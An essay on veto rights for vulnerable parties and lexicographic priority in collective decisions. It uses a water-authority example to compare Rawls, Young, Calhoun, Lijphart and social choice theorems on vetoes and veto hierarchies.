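# Veto rights for vulnerable parties in shared decisions, and lexicographic priority

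## Vetoes, priority rules and an example with three parties

A veto is the power to stop a group from choosing one option over another, without the power to decide what it chooses instead. The word is Latin for "I forbid". In the Roman Republic, the tribunes could block the acts of magistrates and the decrees of the Senate on behalf of the plebeians, the common citizens, against the patricians who dominated the Senate. Today each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block any resolution that is not procedural, and nobody can overrule it. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth of the 17th and 18th centuries, any legislator could block a bill, along with everything else the session had passed, and members did so often enough to paralyse the parliament.

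A group that loses every vote may need a veto to protect itself, but a veto strong enough to do that can also block everyone else. One response is to replace a general veto, which covers every decision, with a category veto, which covers only outcomes of a stated kind, such as those that endanger one party's drinking water. Another is to give the group no veto and rank outcomes by its interests first, using everyone else's interests only to break ties. This is called lexicographic (or lexical) priority because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

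Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, define a vetoer as a voter who, by ranking x above y, ensures that y does not defeat x. The two may still tie, so a veto does not guarantee that x defeats y. A voter is decisive over that pair if ranking x above y always makes x defeat y. The economist Kenneth Arrow called a voter who is decisive over every pair a dictator.

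### The water authority

Suppose a water authority serves three parties: a downstream village of 200 people, a group of farms, and a town. The farms and the town have 10,000 people between them. The authority can keep things as they are and release no extra water (plan D), or choose one of three plans that release some. Extra water benefits the farms and the town but raises the chance that the village's supply fails. A failure costs the village 50 million, or 250,000 per person. The amounts below are in millions a year.

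| Plan | Yearly risk that the village supply fails | Joint gain to farms and town | Expected loss to the village | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.1% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.2% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| C | 5% | 14 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

Under these rules, a party is vulnerable if it could lose something it cannot recover and is too small or too weak to win a vote. The village meets both conditions. Under plan C, the chance of at least one failure within ten years is about 40%, and the villagers are 2% of the people the authority serves. A farm can earn back one season's lost income. The town might also have something irreplaceable to lose, but it has enough votes to win.

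Giving the villagers heavier votes in proportion to their stakes would not help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, in a choice between two options, total welfare is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what that person has at stake. Between B and C, the village has 2.4 million at stake, or 12,000 per person, and the farms and town have 4 million, or 400 per person. Each villager's vote would count thirty times as much as anyone else's, and C would still win. Weighting votes by stakes selects the same option as comparing the sums, so anyone who objects to choosing by the sum needs a different rule.

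### Three rules and three answers

| Rule | Plan chosen | Village's yearly risk | What farms and town forgo compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up expected gains and losses | C | 5% | 0 |
| Village veto over plans with risk above 1%, then add up | B | 0.2% | 4 million |
| Strict lexical priority for the village | D | 0% | 14 million |

C has the highest total, at 11.5 million against 9.9 million for B. This ranking depends on valuing the village's loss from a failure at 50 million. If the figure were above about 83 million, B would overtake C. Any price for a loss that its victims cannot recover is open to dispute, so the villagers have good reason to want a protection that does not depend on one.

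The veto removes that dependence but makes the result depend on the threshold. Once the village has vetoed C, the choice among D, A and B goes to the option with the largest sum of gains and losses, which is B by a wide margin. Any threshold from 0.2% to just under 5% gives the same result, so the exact figure of 1% matters little in this example. At a lower threshold, such as 0.15%, the village could also block B, and the authority would be left with A and its gain of 1 million.

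Lexical priority leads to D because D is the only plan with no risk. The standard modern statement of the idea is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), which describes a "serial or lexical order" of principles in which each one is considered only when those before it are fully met or do not apply. Rawls also warned that the later principles will never be considered unless the earlier ones have a limited application and set requirements that people can fulfil. "Make the village as safe as possible" has no such limit. If one plan is even slightly safer than the rest, it is chosen, and the gains of 10,000 people are never considered. "Keep the village's risk at or below 1%" is a requirement that the authority can fulfil, and three of the four plans fulfil it. The veto with a threshold, if the village always uses it, is therefore also a lexical order, but its first principle is modest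 enough that B can still be chosen.

*On the Lexical Ordering of Social States According To Rawls' Principles* (1992) reads Rawls as holding that no gain to the better-off, however large, can justify even a minute loss to the least prosperous. Few people appear to treat their own interests that way. *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics* (Cooter, 1989) defends such orderings but concedes that studies of consumer demand do not find them. Suppose the farms and the town offered the village 1 million a year to accept plan B, which is 5,000 a head against an expected loss of 500. Many villagers would probably accept, but a rule based only on the risk to the village's supply would prevent them from doing so.

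A general veto would let the village accept, but it would also let the village hold out for far more, since B is worth 10 million to the others and they cannot have it without the village's consent. Under the category veto, the village can bargain only over C, because B lies below the threshold.

A veto also takes effect only if its holder chooses to use it, whereas the authority's engineers could apply lexical priority from a table of risks without asking the villagers. If the village ranks the plans by risk, lexical priority still makes it a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, because the group's ranking follows the village's whenever the village prefers one plan to another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, a person can fit that definition without having any power or control over the outcome.

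### Why a veto favours the default

The default is the outcome that stands when the group adopts nothing, which in the water example is plan D. If the authority proposes only C and the village vetoes it, the result is D. The group can still get plan B if somebody then proposes it, and the second row of the table above assumes that the authority does. If nobody does, a veto meant to avoid a 5% risk also means losing B, which has a net value of 9.9 million.

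*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines veto players as the individuals or bodies whose agreement is required to change the status quo. In its model, each player accepts only policies closer to its own ideal than the status quo is, and a change can pass only if every player accepts it. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it. Tsebelis calls a player "absorbed" if its position lies between those of existing veto players, because its veto then blocks nothing more. In the water example, the farms and the town rank the plans alike, so once the farms have a general veto, giving the town one as well changes nothing. The village, however, ranks D first and the farms rank it last, so if both hold general vetoes, none of the other three plans can replace D.

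Tsebelis uses the European Union as an example. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, replaced unanimity among governments with qualified majority voting in the Council of Ministers, and within five years hundreds of new laws had completed the single market. The case fits the theory, but the governments had also just committed to building that market, so the new voting rule was not the only cause.

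Whether such stability is good depends on what is being kept stable, as Tsebelis insists. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard criticized James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's unanimity rule for supporting the status quo, "whatever the status quo happens to be" (the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* discusses the passage). The water example supports his objection if the authority has already been running plan C for years. A veto over *changes* would then be useless to the village, which wants a change, and would let the farms keep the dangerous plan in place. A village veto over *outcomes* with a risk above 1% would apply to plan C itself, but then the rules must specify what happens once the village has blocked the default.

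Giving everyone a veto does not solve the problem. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) accepts that this may be reasonable for small committees that value unanimity and can reach it, but rejects it as impractical where preferences are bound to conflict. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, objects more fundamentally to the liberal ideal of government by consent, arguing that a right of consent for everybody is impossible because some vulnerability to other people's authority seems inescapable. When the village blocks a plan, for example, the farms go without water on terms they never agreed to. Any workable scheme therefore has to limit who may block what. It may restrict the veto to a category, rank the holders in tiers, or ration blocking power by group size, as in Hervé Moulin's scheme, which *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) discusses.

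### Four conditions on group decisions

Theorists of group decisions judge rules by the conditions they satisfy. Four of these conditions matter most for vetoes.

The *Pareto principle* requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. If there were a plan E with a risk of 0.3% and a gain of 9 million, all three parties would prefer B to E, so the group would have to as well. The principle does not rank any of the original four plans above another, because the village's order (D, A, B, C) is the reverse of the order that the farms and the town share.

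*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. The Borda count, which gives points by position, violates this condition. In the example, each of the three parties gives three points to its favourite plan, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. C then beats B by six points to five. If the village moves B from third place to first, B wins by seven to six, although no party has changed its ranking of B against C.

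*Neutrality* requires a rule to treat all options alike, so that if two plans trade places in everyone's ranking, they trade places in the result. If a rule also satisfies independence, a power over one pair of plans becomes a power over every pair. A category veto deliberately breaks neutrality, since the village may block C but not B. Rules with a built-in default also break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury that needs a supermajority to convict, and notes that a presumption of innocence may justify the unequal treatment. Independence is more permissive. Its entry on Arrow's theorem explains that a rule satisfying independence may "shift gears" from one pair of options to the next according to the options' features. A risk to drinking water could be one such feature.

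*Acyclicity* requires that the group's strict preferences never run in a circle. Suppose the farms and the town disagreed, so that the village ranks A over B over C, the farms B over C over A, and the town C over A over B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each plan loses to another, so majority voting does not select one for the authority to adopt.

Although these conditions look harmless individually, together they can give at least one voter a general veto. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved this in 1977, in a theorem that Holliday and Pacuit restate. The theorem applies when there are at least as many options as voters and the rule satisfies independence, neutrality, acyclicity and the mild requirement that extra support never hurts an option. With four plans and three parties, the water authority has enough options for the theorem to apply.

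### Four questions about any veto

Whether a veto protects the village or stalls the authority depends on details that the word "veto" leaves open.

1. **Who holds it?** It might be each villager, a majority of them, or an official acting in their name. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius used the plebeians' own veto against a land reform that his fellow tribune Tiberius Gracchus had brought forward, and the assembly removed him on the ground that a tribune must represent the plebeians.
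2. **What does it cover?** "Plans with a yearly risk above 1%" is a narrow category. "Plans that affect the village" takes in all three plans that release water, and probably the authority's budget too.
3. **Who decides whether an issue is covered?** If the village may declare that B's true risk is 2%, its category veto is a general one in practice. If the authority has the last word, it can put C's risk at 0.9% and the veto disappears.
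4. **What is the default?** With D as the default, a refusal keeps the village safe at the expense of the farms and the town. With C as the default, a veto over changes leaves the village exposed for as long as anyone else can refuse.

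## The proposal that oppressed groups should veto policies that affect them directly

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) argued for a category veto in her article *Polity and Group Difference* (1989) and her book *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She was criticizing the ideal of universal citizenship, in which the law treats everyone alike and citizens set aside their group loyalties when they debate public matters. She argued that where some groups dominate others, this ideal favours the dominant ones.

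In the book, Young proposes that every oppressed group receive public money to organize itself and a share in making policy, with officials obliged to show that they have considered the group's views. She also proposes "group veto power regarding specific policies that affect a group directly", such as reproductive rights for women and land use for Indian reservations.

### Which groups qualify

To hold a veto, a group must be a social group, meaning people who feel an affinity because they share practices or a way of life that differ from those of at least one other group. People who share only an interest do not qualify. Young's example is the people who receive acid rain from smokestacks in Ohio. People who share only beliefs, such as socialists or anti-abortionists, do not qualify either.

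The group must also be oppressed. Young's essay *Five Faces of Oppression* treats oppression as structural, meaning that ordinary norms, habits and rules can oppress a group without any tyrant intending it. The five faces are exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, violence and "cultural imperialism", in which a dominant group's experience is taken as the norm.

Like the victims of acid rain, the 200 people in the downstream village of the water example would get no veto under these conditions, unless they also belonged to an oppressed group such as an Indigenous community. Young's proposal protects people because of their standing in society. A veto over plans with a risk above 1% depends instead on what a plan could do to them, so even a prosperous village could have one.

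### From a voice to a veto

The argument for the veto runs roughly as follows.

1. In open debate, members of privileged groups speak more and speak more persuasively. Young cites Jane Mansbridge's study of a New England town meeting, in which women, Black people, and poor and working-class people took part less than others.
2. The outlook of the privileged then passes for the general one, and rules with neutral wording fit their lives best. Leave rules that take men's working lives as the norm, for example, end up classing childbirth as a "disability".
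3. Appeals to impartiality do not correct this, because nobody can step entirely outside their own social position.
4. Oppressed groups therefore need a guaranteed voice of their own.
5. Privileged people benefit from some of the arrangements that harm the oppressed, so they may hear the case and still reject it. On policies that affect it directly, the group needs a power to block.

Most of Young's reasons support guaranteeing oppressed groups a voice. A guaranteed voice makes the agenda fairer, brings more needs into the open and makes people defend their claims as matters of justice. It also adds knowledge about what policies do, a point she develops in her later *Social Difference as a Political Resource*. But a group with a guaranteed voice can still lose the vote. Only the last step of her argument supports a veto, and it relies on the claim that privilege depends partly on other people's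 oppression, which is truer of some policies than of others.

American Indians are the best case for a group veto. Congress recognized tribal governments in the 1930s, then tried to end its relationship with the tribes in the 1950s. Young wanted the United States to give up its absolute power to alter or abolish Indian rights. She put the number of American Indians at just over a million, which would entitle them to about two of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, enough to give them a voice but not to block a policy.

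The same reasoning does not apply to women, who are more than half the electorate. Kymlicka (1993), in *Group Representation in Canadian Politics*, reported that women held only 13% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons, but more seats could correct that without a veto. He also distinguishes two grounds for special representation. Disadvantage in the political process justifies temporary measures to include a group. A right of self-government, which he recognizes for Aboriginal peoples and the Québécois, is permanent and limits what the central government may do to them. By this distinction, a veto over reservation land seems to be part of self-government, while a veto for women would have to be temporary. It would be hard to withdraw, however, because abolishing it would directly affect women, and they could therefore veto the abolition.

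### Calhoun's concurrent majority and Lijphart's mutual veto

The idea of protecting a minority by requiring its consent is much older than Young. Its most famous American advocate, John C. Calhoun, was a defender of slavery. In *A Disquisition on Government*, he argued that people feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others, so any majority will use the government to enrich itself. Even a perfectly equal tax can enrich one region at the expense of the others if the government spends the proceeds there.

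Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a former vice-president, concluded that a "concurrent majority" had to replace voting by numbers. Each major interest would decide through its own majority, and the government could act only if all of them consented. He did not think that this would paralyse the country, because the fear of anarchy would force the interests to compromise. But that pressure works only on interests that a standstill would hurt, so an interest that is comfortable with the default can wait instead of compromising.

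The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the idea its main modern form in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He made a "mutual veto", which he equated with Calhoun's concurrent majority, one of the features of power-sharing government in divided societies. The veto protects a community's "vital interests". *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) defines these as interests basic to a community's identity, such as its language or religion, or fundamental to its members' life chances, such as education or housing. Proportional seats cannot secure these interests, because a community with 30% of the seats still loses every vote in which the other 70% combine. Lijphart worried that such defeats would end cooperation between the communities' leaders.

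| | Calhoun | Lijphart | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the veto | Every major interest | Every main community | Oppressed social groups only |
| What it covers | Government action in general | Vital interests | Policies that affect the group directly |
| Main purpose | Stop majorities from exploiting minorities | Keep communities cooperating | Offset unequal power |

Lijphart gave three reasons why minorities would not abuse the veto: others could use it against them in turn, having it would make them feel secure, and everyone would see the danger of deadlock. Vetoes have a mixed record in practice. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* points out that a veto rewards parties for presenting more and more issues as vital, and that parties in Lebanon have used theirs to stop electoral reforms meant to curb corruption. Young also cannot rely on Lijphart's first reason, because the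 privileged have no veto under her scheme and so cannot use one to retaliate against a group that overuses its own.

### Would Young's conditions have stopped Calhoun?

Calhoun's theory attempted to protect a minority, the South, and the Confederate constitution later embodied it, as Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* notes. The minority he had in mind did not include the people Southerners enslaved, who had no vote even though they made up more than half of South Carolina's population in the 1850 census. The University of Oregon's *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government* identify the assumption that made this exclusion possible. Calhoun denied that the nation had a single interest but took for granted that each interest within it was united.

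Young's conditions would reverse the result, giving enslaved people a veto and denying one to slaveholders, who were not oppressed. She also applies her principle inside groups, so a Black caucus should give women specific representation and a women's caucus should do the same for Black people. Under this rule, nobody could claim to speak for "the South" while silencing most of South Carolina's people.

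Denying slaveholders a veto depends on the condition of oppression, because emancipation affected them very directly and so would have met the other condition. Somebody therefore has to judge who is oppressed, and in the 1840s that would have been an electorate of free white men, many of whom believed that federal tariffs were plundering the South. Young recognized that if oppressed groups are missing from the convention that grants vetoes, nobody there will secure one for them, and if they are present and effective, they may not need one. She called this a paradox of political origins that no philosophical argument can resolve. Her conditions exclude Calhoun's use of the veto in principle, but people could still misapply them.

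Poor white Southerners are a harder case, since Young counts poor people among the oppressed. Suppose they had feared that emancipation would lower their wages and had vetoed it. The enslaved would also have had a veto, but slavery already existed, and a veto over new policies could not have abolished it. Calhoun's own version would have served the enslaved better. He wanted to require each interest's consent "either to put or to keep the government in action", which covers the enforcement of existing laws. Slavery relied on courts, patrols and fugitive slave laws, so people who could halt all of these could have done much to end it. Young's wording does not make clear whether her veto covers existing policies.

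### Too many groups, and no agreed spokesman

Young thought that limiting representation to oppressed groups would keep the number of groups manageable. Kymlicka replies that her list for the United States seems to cover 80% of the population, or nearly everyone except fairly young, well-off, able-bodied, heterosexual white men. The list has about a dozen entries, most of which overlap. If a policy directly affected twelve groups and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of vetoing it, the policy would avoid a veto only 28% of the time.

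Young answers that political parties and trade unions have created caucuses for many groups without setting off endless new demands. Kymlicka accepts this and adds that Canadian courts already have to decide which groups are disadvantaged when they interpret the country's equality guarantees. But these precedents mostly concern seats, caucuses and affirmative action. An additional veto can stop a policy that everybody else wants, while an additional seat only slightly dilutes the others.

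Another critic, in *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* (2020), objects that Young's categories are arbitrary and inconsistent and "essentialize" some groups, meaning they attribute a fixed nature to them. Young explicitly rejected fixed natures. In her account, people belong to a group because they identify with it, other members accept them, and outsiders place them in it, and all of this can change. This is a plausible description of social life, but it is difficult to administer because somebody has to know who a group's members are before the group can cast a veto.

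The proposal also needs a way to choose who casts the veto. Kymlicka compares two models of representation. In New Zealand, Māori voters on a separate roll elect their own members of parliament, who answer to them. Canada's National Action Committee on the Status of Women proposed reserving half the Senate seats for women, with the whole electorate choosing the senators. If these senators held the women's veto over reproductive policy, men would have as much say as women in choosing who used it. A separate women's roll would fix this, but women disagree about abortion, so the larger side would control a veto that nominally belongs to all women.

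### Members whom the veto harms

A group's veto can also block outsiders from helping some of its members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court declined to intervene against a tribal rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe but admitted the children of men who did so. Congress could still have passed a law to help these women. If the Pueblo had held a veto over federal policies that affect it directly, it could have blocked that law.

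Young replied that group rights add to the general rights of citizens and must never justify taking those away, and that oppressed subgroups should have their own representation. The first principle would help the women if a court enforced it. Representation would let them block a new rule, but not the existing one that harmed them.

### What counts as a direct effect

Young describes the veto in two different ways. When she proposes it, it covers policies that affect a group "directly". When she answers the objection that it would stall decisions, she describes policies that "fundamentally and uniquely affect" the group. A national budget directly affects poor, old and disabled people, but it also affects everyone else, so each of these groups could block it under the first description but not under the second.

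The narrower wording would prevent most of the deadlock, but it would also exclude many of the policies that made Young want a veto. Her argument began with rules that look neutral and apply to everybody but put some groups at a disadvantage, and such rules almost never affect one group uniquely.

A fixed list of topics would avoid this vagueness. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* objects that parties negotiating a list have a strong incentive to make it as long as possible, and that constitutions are hard to amend when a community's interests change. It prefers a "justificatory test", which requires a party to defend its veto with reasons that others could accept. Human rights law partly specifies which reasons count. Courts could apply the test, though the article suggests that equality and human rights commissions might do it better. The test would have made it hard for parties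 in Northern Ireland to keep vetoing same-sex marriage.

If an outside arbiter reviews its vetoes, a community no longer has the last word on its own vital interests. Young could readily accept a duty to give reasons, because she wanted groups to justify their claims to people in other social positions. An outside arbiter is harder to reconcile with her view that nobody judges from an impartial standpoint. But without some outside check, a veto limited to one category of policy can become a general veto.

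### When the default is already unjust

Young answered the complaint that vetoes would bring government to a halt by saying that groups often have compatible views, and that a stalled decision "may sometimes be just" if the alternative is to override the oppressed. This is persuasive for reservation land, where a refusal leaves the land as it is, but much weaker where the default hurts the group. Disabled people who cannot enter public buildings need somebody to pass a law and pay for ramps, and a veto would not help them get either. In an American state that already bans abortion, a women's veto over changes would not enable women who oppose the ban to lift it. If women who support the ban controlled the veto, they could use it to keep the ban in place.

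Young recognized the danger of blocking power when she argued against autonomous towns. She imagined a town that controlled the only large source of water in a dry farming district and could charge its neighbours high prices for it. She concluded that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. A veto over land use could put a group in the same position as that town if a neighbouring community depended on a pipeline across the group's land.

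### Delay, consultation, seats and courts

Belgium shows how much a power to delay can achieve. If a language group in its House of Representatives thinks a bill threatens the group's vital interests, it can ring an "alarm bell" that suspends the bill for 30 days. The federal cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers and decides unanimously, then has to find a solution. If it fails, the government will almost certainly have to resign. The groups have rarely used the procedure, according to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, though they may be settling disputes before they reach that point. The delay is effective because it sends the bill to a body where each side can block it. Without such a body, a 30-day delay would only postpone plan C for the village in the water example.

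A duty to consult is weaker than a veto. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada required governments to consult Indigenous peoples before decisions that might harm rights they claim but have not yet proved. The court added that this duty does not give them a veto. Consultation can correct ignorance, which much of Young's argument concerns, but it does little against a majority that understands the harm and benefits from it.

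Reserved seats at least ensure that members of the group are present for the vote. Kymlicka reports evidence that one or two members from a marginalized group are likely to be ignored, so a small group may need more seats than its numbers would give it. He also mentions critics' complaint that New Zealand's Māori seats make non-Māori feel excused from taking an interest in Māori affairs. The political scientist Mala Htun, drawing on France, India and Peru, finds that reserved seats suit ethnic groups, whose boundaries tend to match those between parties. Candidate quotas within each party work better for women, who are spread across all parties. This difference probably matters for vetoes too, because an ethnic party can use a veto on its community's behalf, but women seldom have a party of their own.

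Court-enforced rights avoid several of these problems. One person can sue without proving that she speaks for a group, and she can sue her own group's leaders as well as the majority. Calhoun thought that written limits on power were worth little by themselves, because the majority would interpret them loosely and the minority could not enforce its own reading. The aftermath of *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools, partly bears him out. Several Southern legislatures passed resolutions of "interposition", one of Calhoun's names for the veto, in response, and ten years after the ruling only about 1% of Black pupils in the former Confederacy attended school with white ones. The figure rose quickly after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools.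 Here a national majority protected a vulnerable minority by overriding the states that claimed a veto.

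## Veto hierarchies: what the theory of group decisions proves

Calhoun, Lijphart and Young wanted vetoes because they expected majorities to misuse their power. Voting theorists instead started from conditions that do not mention vetoes and proved that only rules with vetoes satisfy them. Under some of these conditions, the vetoers form a hierarchy in which a lower tier affects the decision only when everyone above it is indifferent.

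In this theory, a rule turns individuals' rankings of the options into a group ranking. The rule uses no other information, so a plan's risk affects the group ranking only if it affects how people rank the plan.

### A rule without cycles needs a vetoer

Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, proved that if there are at least as many options as people, any independent, neutral, acyclic and monotonic rule gives somebody a veto. "Monotonic" means that extra support never hurts an option.

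In the case of three parties and three plans, suppose that no party has a veto. Then for each party there is some situation in which it prefers one plan to another but the group ranks them the other way. By monotonicity, the group still overrides that party when both of the others oppose it. By neutrality and independence, the same holds for every pair of plans.

In the circular rankings from the first section, the village ranks A over B over C, the farms B over C over A, and the town C over A over B. Only the farms object to A beating B, only the town objects to B beating C, and only the village objects to C beating A. If no party had a veto, each lone objector would lose, and the group would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Acyclicity rules out such a circle, so some party must have a veto.

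The condition on numbers matters because the circle needs a separate step for each party. With four parties and three plans, the authority could let any three parties override the fourth, so no party would have a veto. A circle of three steps would then need at least nine supporting votes, three for each step. No party can support more than two of the steps unless its own preferences are circular, so four parties can supply only eight votes, and no circle can form.

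The theorem therefore applies mainly to small bodies with many options, such as committees and treaty organizations. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga point out in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (2023) that political elections have far more voters than candidates.

The theorem still constrains large electorates, because it also covers groups. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* states that if you divide the voters into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. Holliday and Pacuit add that if the rule also treats all voters alike, every group of the same size has one. The water authority serves 10,200 people and has four plans, so any 2,550 people could block a plan by voting together. The village has only 200 people, and the theorem would not guarantee a veto to every group of that size unless there were at least 51 plans.

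Blau and Deb's conditions guarantee that somebody can block, but not that the people with the most to lose can. Suppose, for example, that one plan beats another only if more than three-quarters of the people with a preference between them support it. With four plans, this rule never produces a cycle, and any quarter of the population can block. But the farms and the town have 98% of the votes, so C still beats everything else.

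### Why indifference creates lower tiers

If nobody is ever indifferent, one vetoer is also enough to prevent cycles. Every step of a cycle would need the vetoer's agreement, so the vetoer's own preferences would have to form a cycle. Blau and Deb conclude that, in this case, the veto characterizes the rules they study.

This protection fails when the vetoer does not care which of three plans the group adopts, because the remaining people can then produce a cycle by themselves. One of them must therefore have a veto whenever the first vetoer is indifferent, somebody else must have one when both are indifferent, and so on down the list. Blau and Deb call the result "a hierarchy embracing all individuals". Blau and Brown (1978) analyse a similar structure through the people who are "concerned" in a choice, with a separate distribution of power for each possible set of concerned people.

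Packel's *Social Decision Functions and Strongly Decisive Sets* (1977, revised 1980) shows how whole groups can form such tiers. He calls a group strongly decisive if it can impose x over y whenever at least one member prefers x and no member prefers y. He assumes that the whole population is strongly decisive.

Given any two strongly decisive groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise, each would have members outside the other. Suppose the members found only in the first group prefer x to y, those found only in the second prefer y to x, and everybody else is indifferent. The first group could then impose x over y while the second imposed y over x, which is impossible. The strongly decisive groups are therefore all nested.

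Packel calls the innermost group and the bands around it rings. The centre works as a "highly powerful central committee" that acts by consensus, meaning that at least one member wants x and none objects. If all its members are indifferent, the next ring decides the same way. Packel expected a decision to reach the outermost ring only in "the unlikely case of massive indifference".

Suppose the 200 villagers are the central ring. If each had a 99% chance of being indifferent between two plans, and their views were independent, all 200 would be indifferent only about 13% of the time. Villagers who share a water supply probably have similar views, so joint indifference would be more common. But a single villager with a preference would still keep the farms and the town out of the decision.

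Nested groups do not always give some people priority. Under simple majority rule, the only strongly decisive group is the whole population, so that is the only group in the nest and no one has priority. Packel makes his tiers the only possible procedure by adding a condition he calls "rather severe". This condition, unilaterality, allows one member of certain winning groups to settle a choice if no other member objects.

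He also considers full transitivity, which means that if the group ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z. Together with independence and two conditions on unanimous preferences and unanimous indifference, full transitivity implies that every ring contains only one person.

### The village as the first tier

If we treat the village as one voter that ranks plans by risk, and place it above the farms and the town, its ranking alone decides the outcome because it has no ties for the lower tier to break. Plan D wins, as it did under strict lexical priority.

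The lower tier can matter only if the village treats some plans as equal. It could adopt an absolute cut-off, such as counting all risks of 1% or less as equally safe, or a difference threshold, such as ignoring any gap in risk smaller than 0.15 percentage points. These two rules have very different effects.

| How the village compares risks | What the group prefers | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference counts | D over A over B over C | D |
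| Risks of 1% or less are equal | B over A over D over C | B |
| Gaps below 0.15 points do not count | B over A, A over D, D over B, and all three over C | None |

With the cut-off, the village is indifferent among D, A and B, so the farms and the town choose B. With the difference threshold, B and A are only 0.1 points apart, so the lower tier decides and prefers B. A and D are also 0.1 points apart, and the lower tier prefers A. But B and D are 0.2 points apart, so the village decides and prefers D. Each of the four plans loses to another.

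In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) describes an employer whose hiring rule can produce the same kind of cycle as the village's. The employer values intelligence most but knows that test scores are unreliable, so if two applicants score within three points of each other, the employer hires the more experienced one. An engineer's estimate of the village's risk is also uncertain, so a difference threshold that ignores a gap of 0.1 points seems sensible.

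Tversky showed that people do choose this way. He offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles from a series of five, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Many students chose the bigger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better odds when they were at opposite ends. From 18 students in a preliminary session, Tversky selected eight who had shown this pattern and tested them once a week for five weeks. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of those six.

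He selected the students for the pattern, so the experiment shows that such cycles can persist but not how common they are. The participants were almost certain their choices had been consistent. A water authority could likewise use a difference threshold for years without noticing the problem if it compared only two plans at a time.

An absolute cut-off cannot cause this problem. Houy and Tadenuma (2007) prove in *Lexicographic Compositions of Multiple Criteria for Decision Making* that applying two criteria in order of priority never creates a cycle if the first is transitive and ranks every pair, and the second is acyclic. A 1% cut-off satisfies the condition on the first criterion because it sorts every plan into one of two classes. A difference threshold is not transitive, since the village treats D as equal to A and A as equal to B, but not D as equal to B.

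The cut-off is more arbitrary, however. It treats risks of 0% and 1% as equal but gives a plan with a 1% risk absolute priority over one with a 1.01% risk. A dispute over a hundredth of a percentage point near the cut-off could decide whether the village's interests override everyone else's.

### Merging criteria or filtering in sequence

The method in the table above is to merge the village's and the lower tier's rankings into one and then look for a plan that no other plan beats. Houy and Tadenuma contrast this with filtering in sequence, where the authority first discards every plan that another plan beats on the first criterion, then applies the second criterion to the remaining plans.

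Filtering can give an answer where merging produces a cycle. With the 0.15-point threshold, the authority discards B and C because their risks exceed D's by 0.2 and 5 points. It keeps A, which is only 0.1 points riskier than D. The farms and the town then choose A over D.

Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, use filtering for this reason. They also explain why one might want a threshold. Under strict lexical priority, a house buyer who cares most about price would have to give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars, which few buyers would do.

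The result of filtering can depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a drought order requires the authority to release some water, which rules out D. A is now the safest plan and B is only 0.1 points riskier, so both pass the first stage. The farms and the town then choose B instead of A, even though the order removed only a plan that the authority was not going to adopt.

This violates what Houy and Tadenuma call contraction consistency, the requirement that a chosen option remain chosen when other options are removed. People who control the agenda can benefit from such a procedure. By keeping D off the list, the farms and the town would increase their gain from 1 million to 10 million. If D were missing, the village could restore the original result by proposing another plan with almost no risk, even a useless one, to eliminate B.

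Houy and Tadenuma prove that filtering is consistent in this sense only when it selects the same options as merging. With the 1% cut-off, the two procedures agree, and both select B whether or not D is available. This seems a strong reason to write a protective rule as an absolute limit on risk, even though where to set the limit is arbitrary.

The order of the criteria still matters when there is a cut-off. If the authority considered the gains to the farms and the town first, both procedures would select C. Houy and Tadenuma show that when people merge their criteria, the order makes a difference whenever the criteria rank some pair of options in opposite ways. A vulnerable party needs priority in exactly these cases, when its interests conflict with other people's.

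### When two members of a tier disagree

Now suppose the first tier has two members instead of one, the village and the farms, with the town below them. The village and the farms have opposite rankings, so the authority is left with its default, plan D, as when both hold general vetoes. Nobody consults the town, because neither first-tier member is indifferent.

Treating the disagreement as a tie and letting the town decide can bring back cycles. In the three circular rankings from earlier, the village and the farms both prefer B to C, so B beats C. They disagree about A and B, so the town decides that A beats B. They also disagree about A and C, and the town decides that C beats A, which completes a cycle. To avoid this, disagreement among the members of a tier must be able to end the process.

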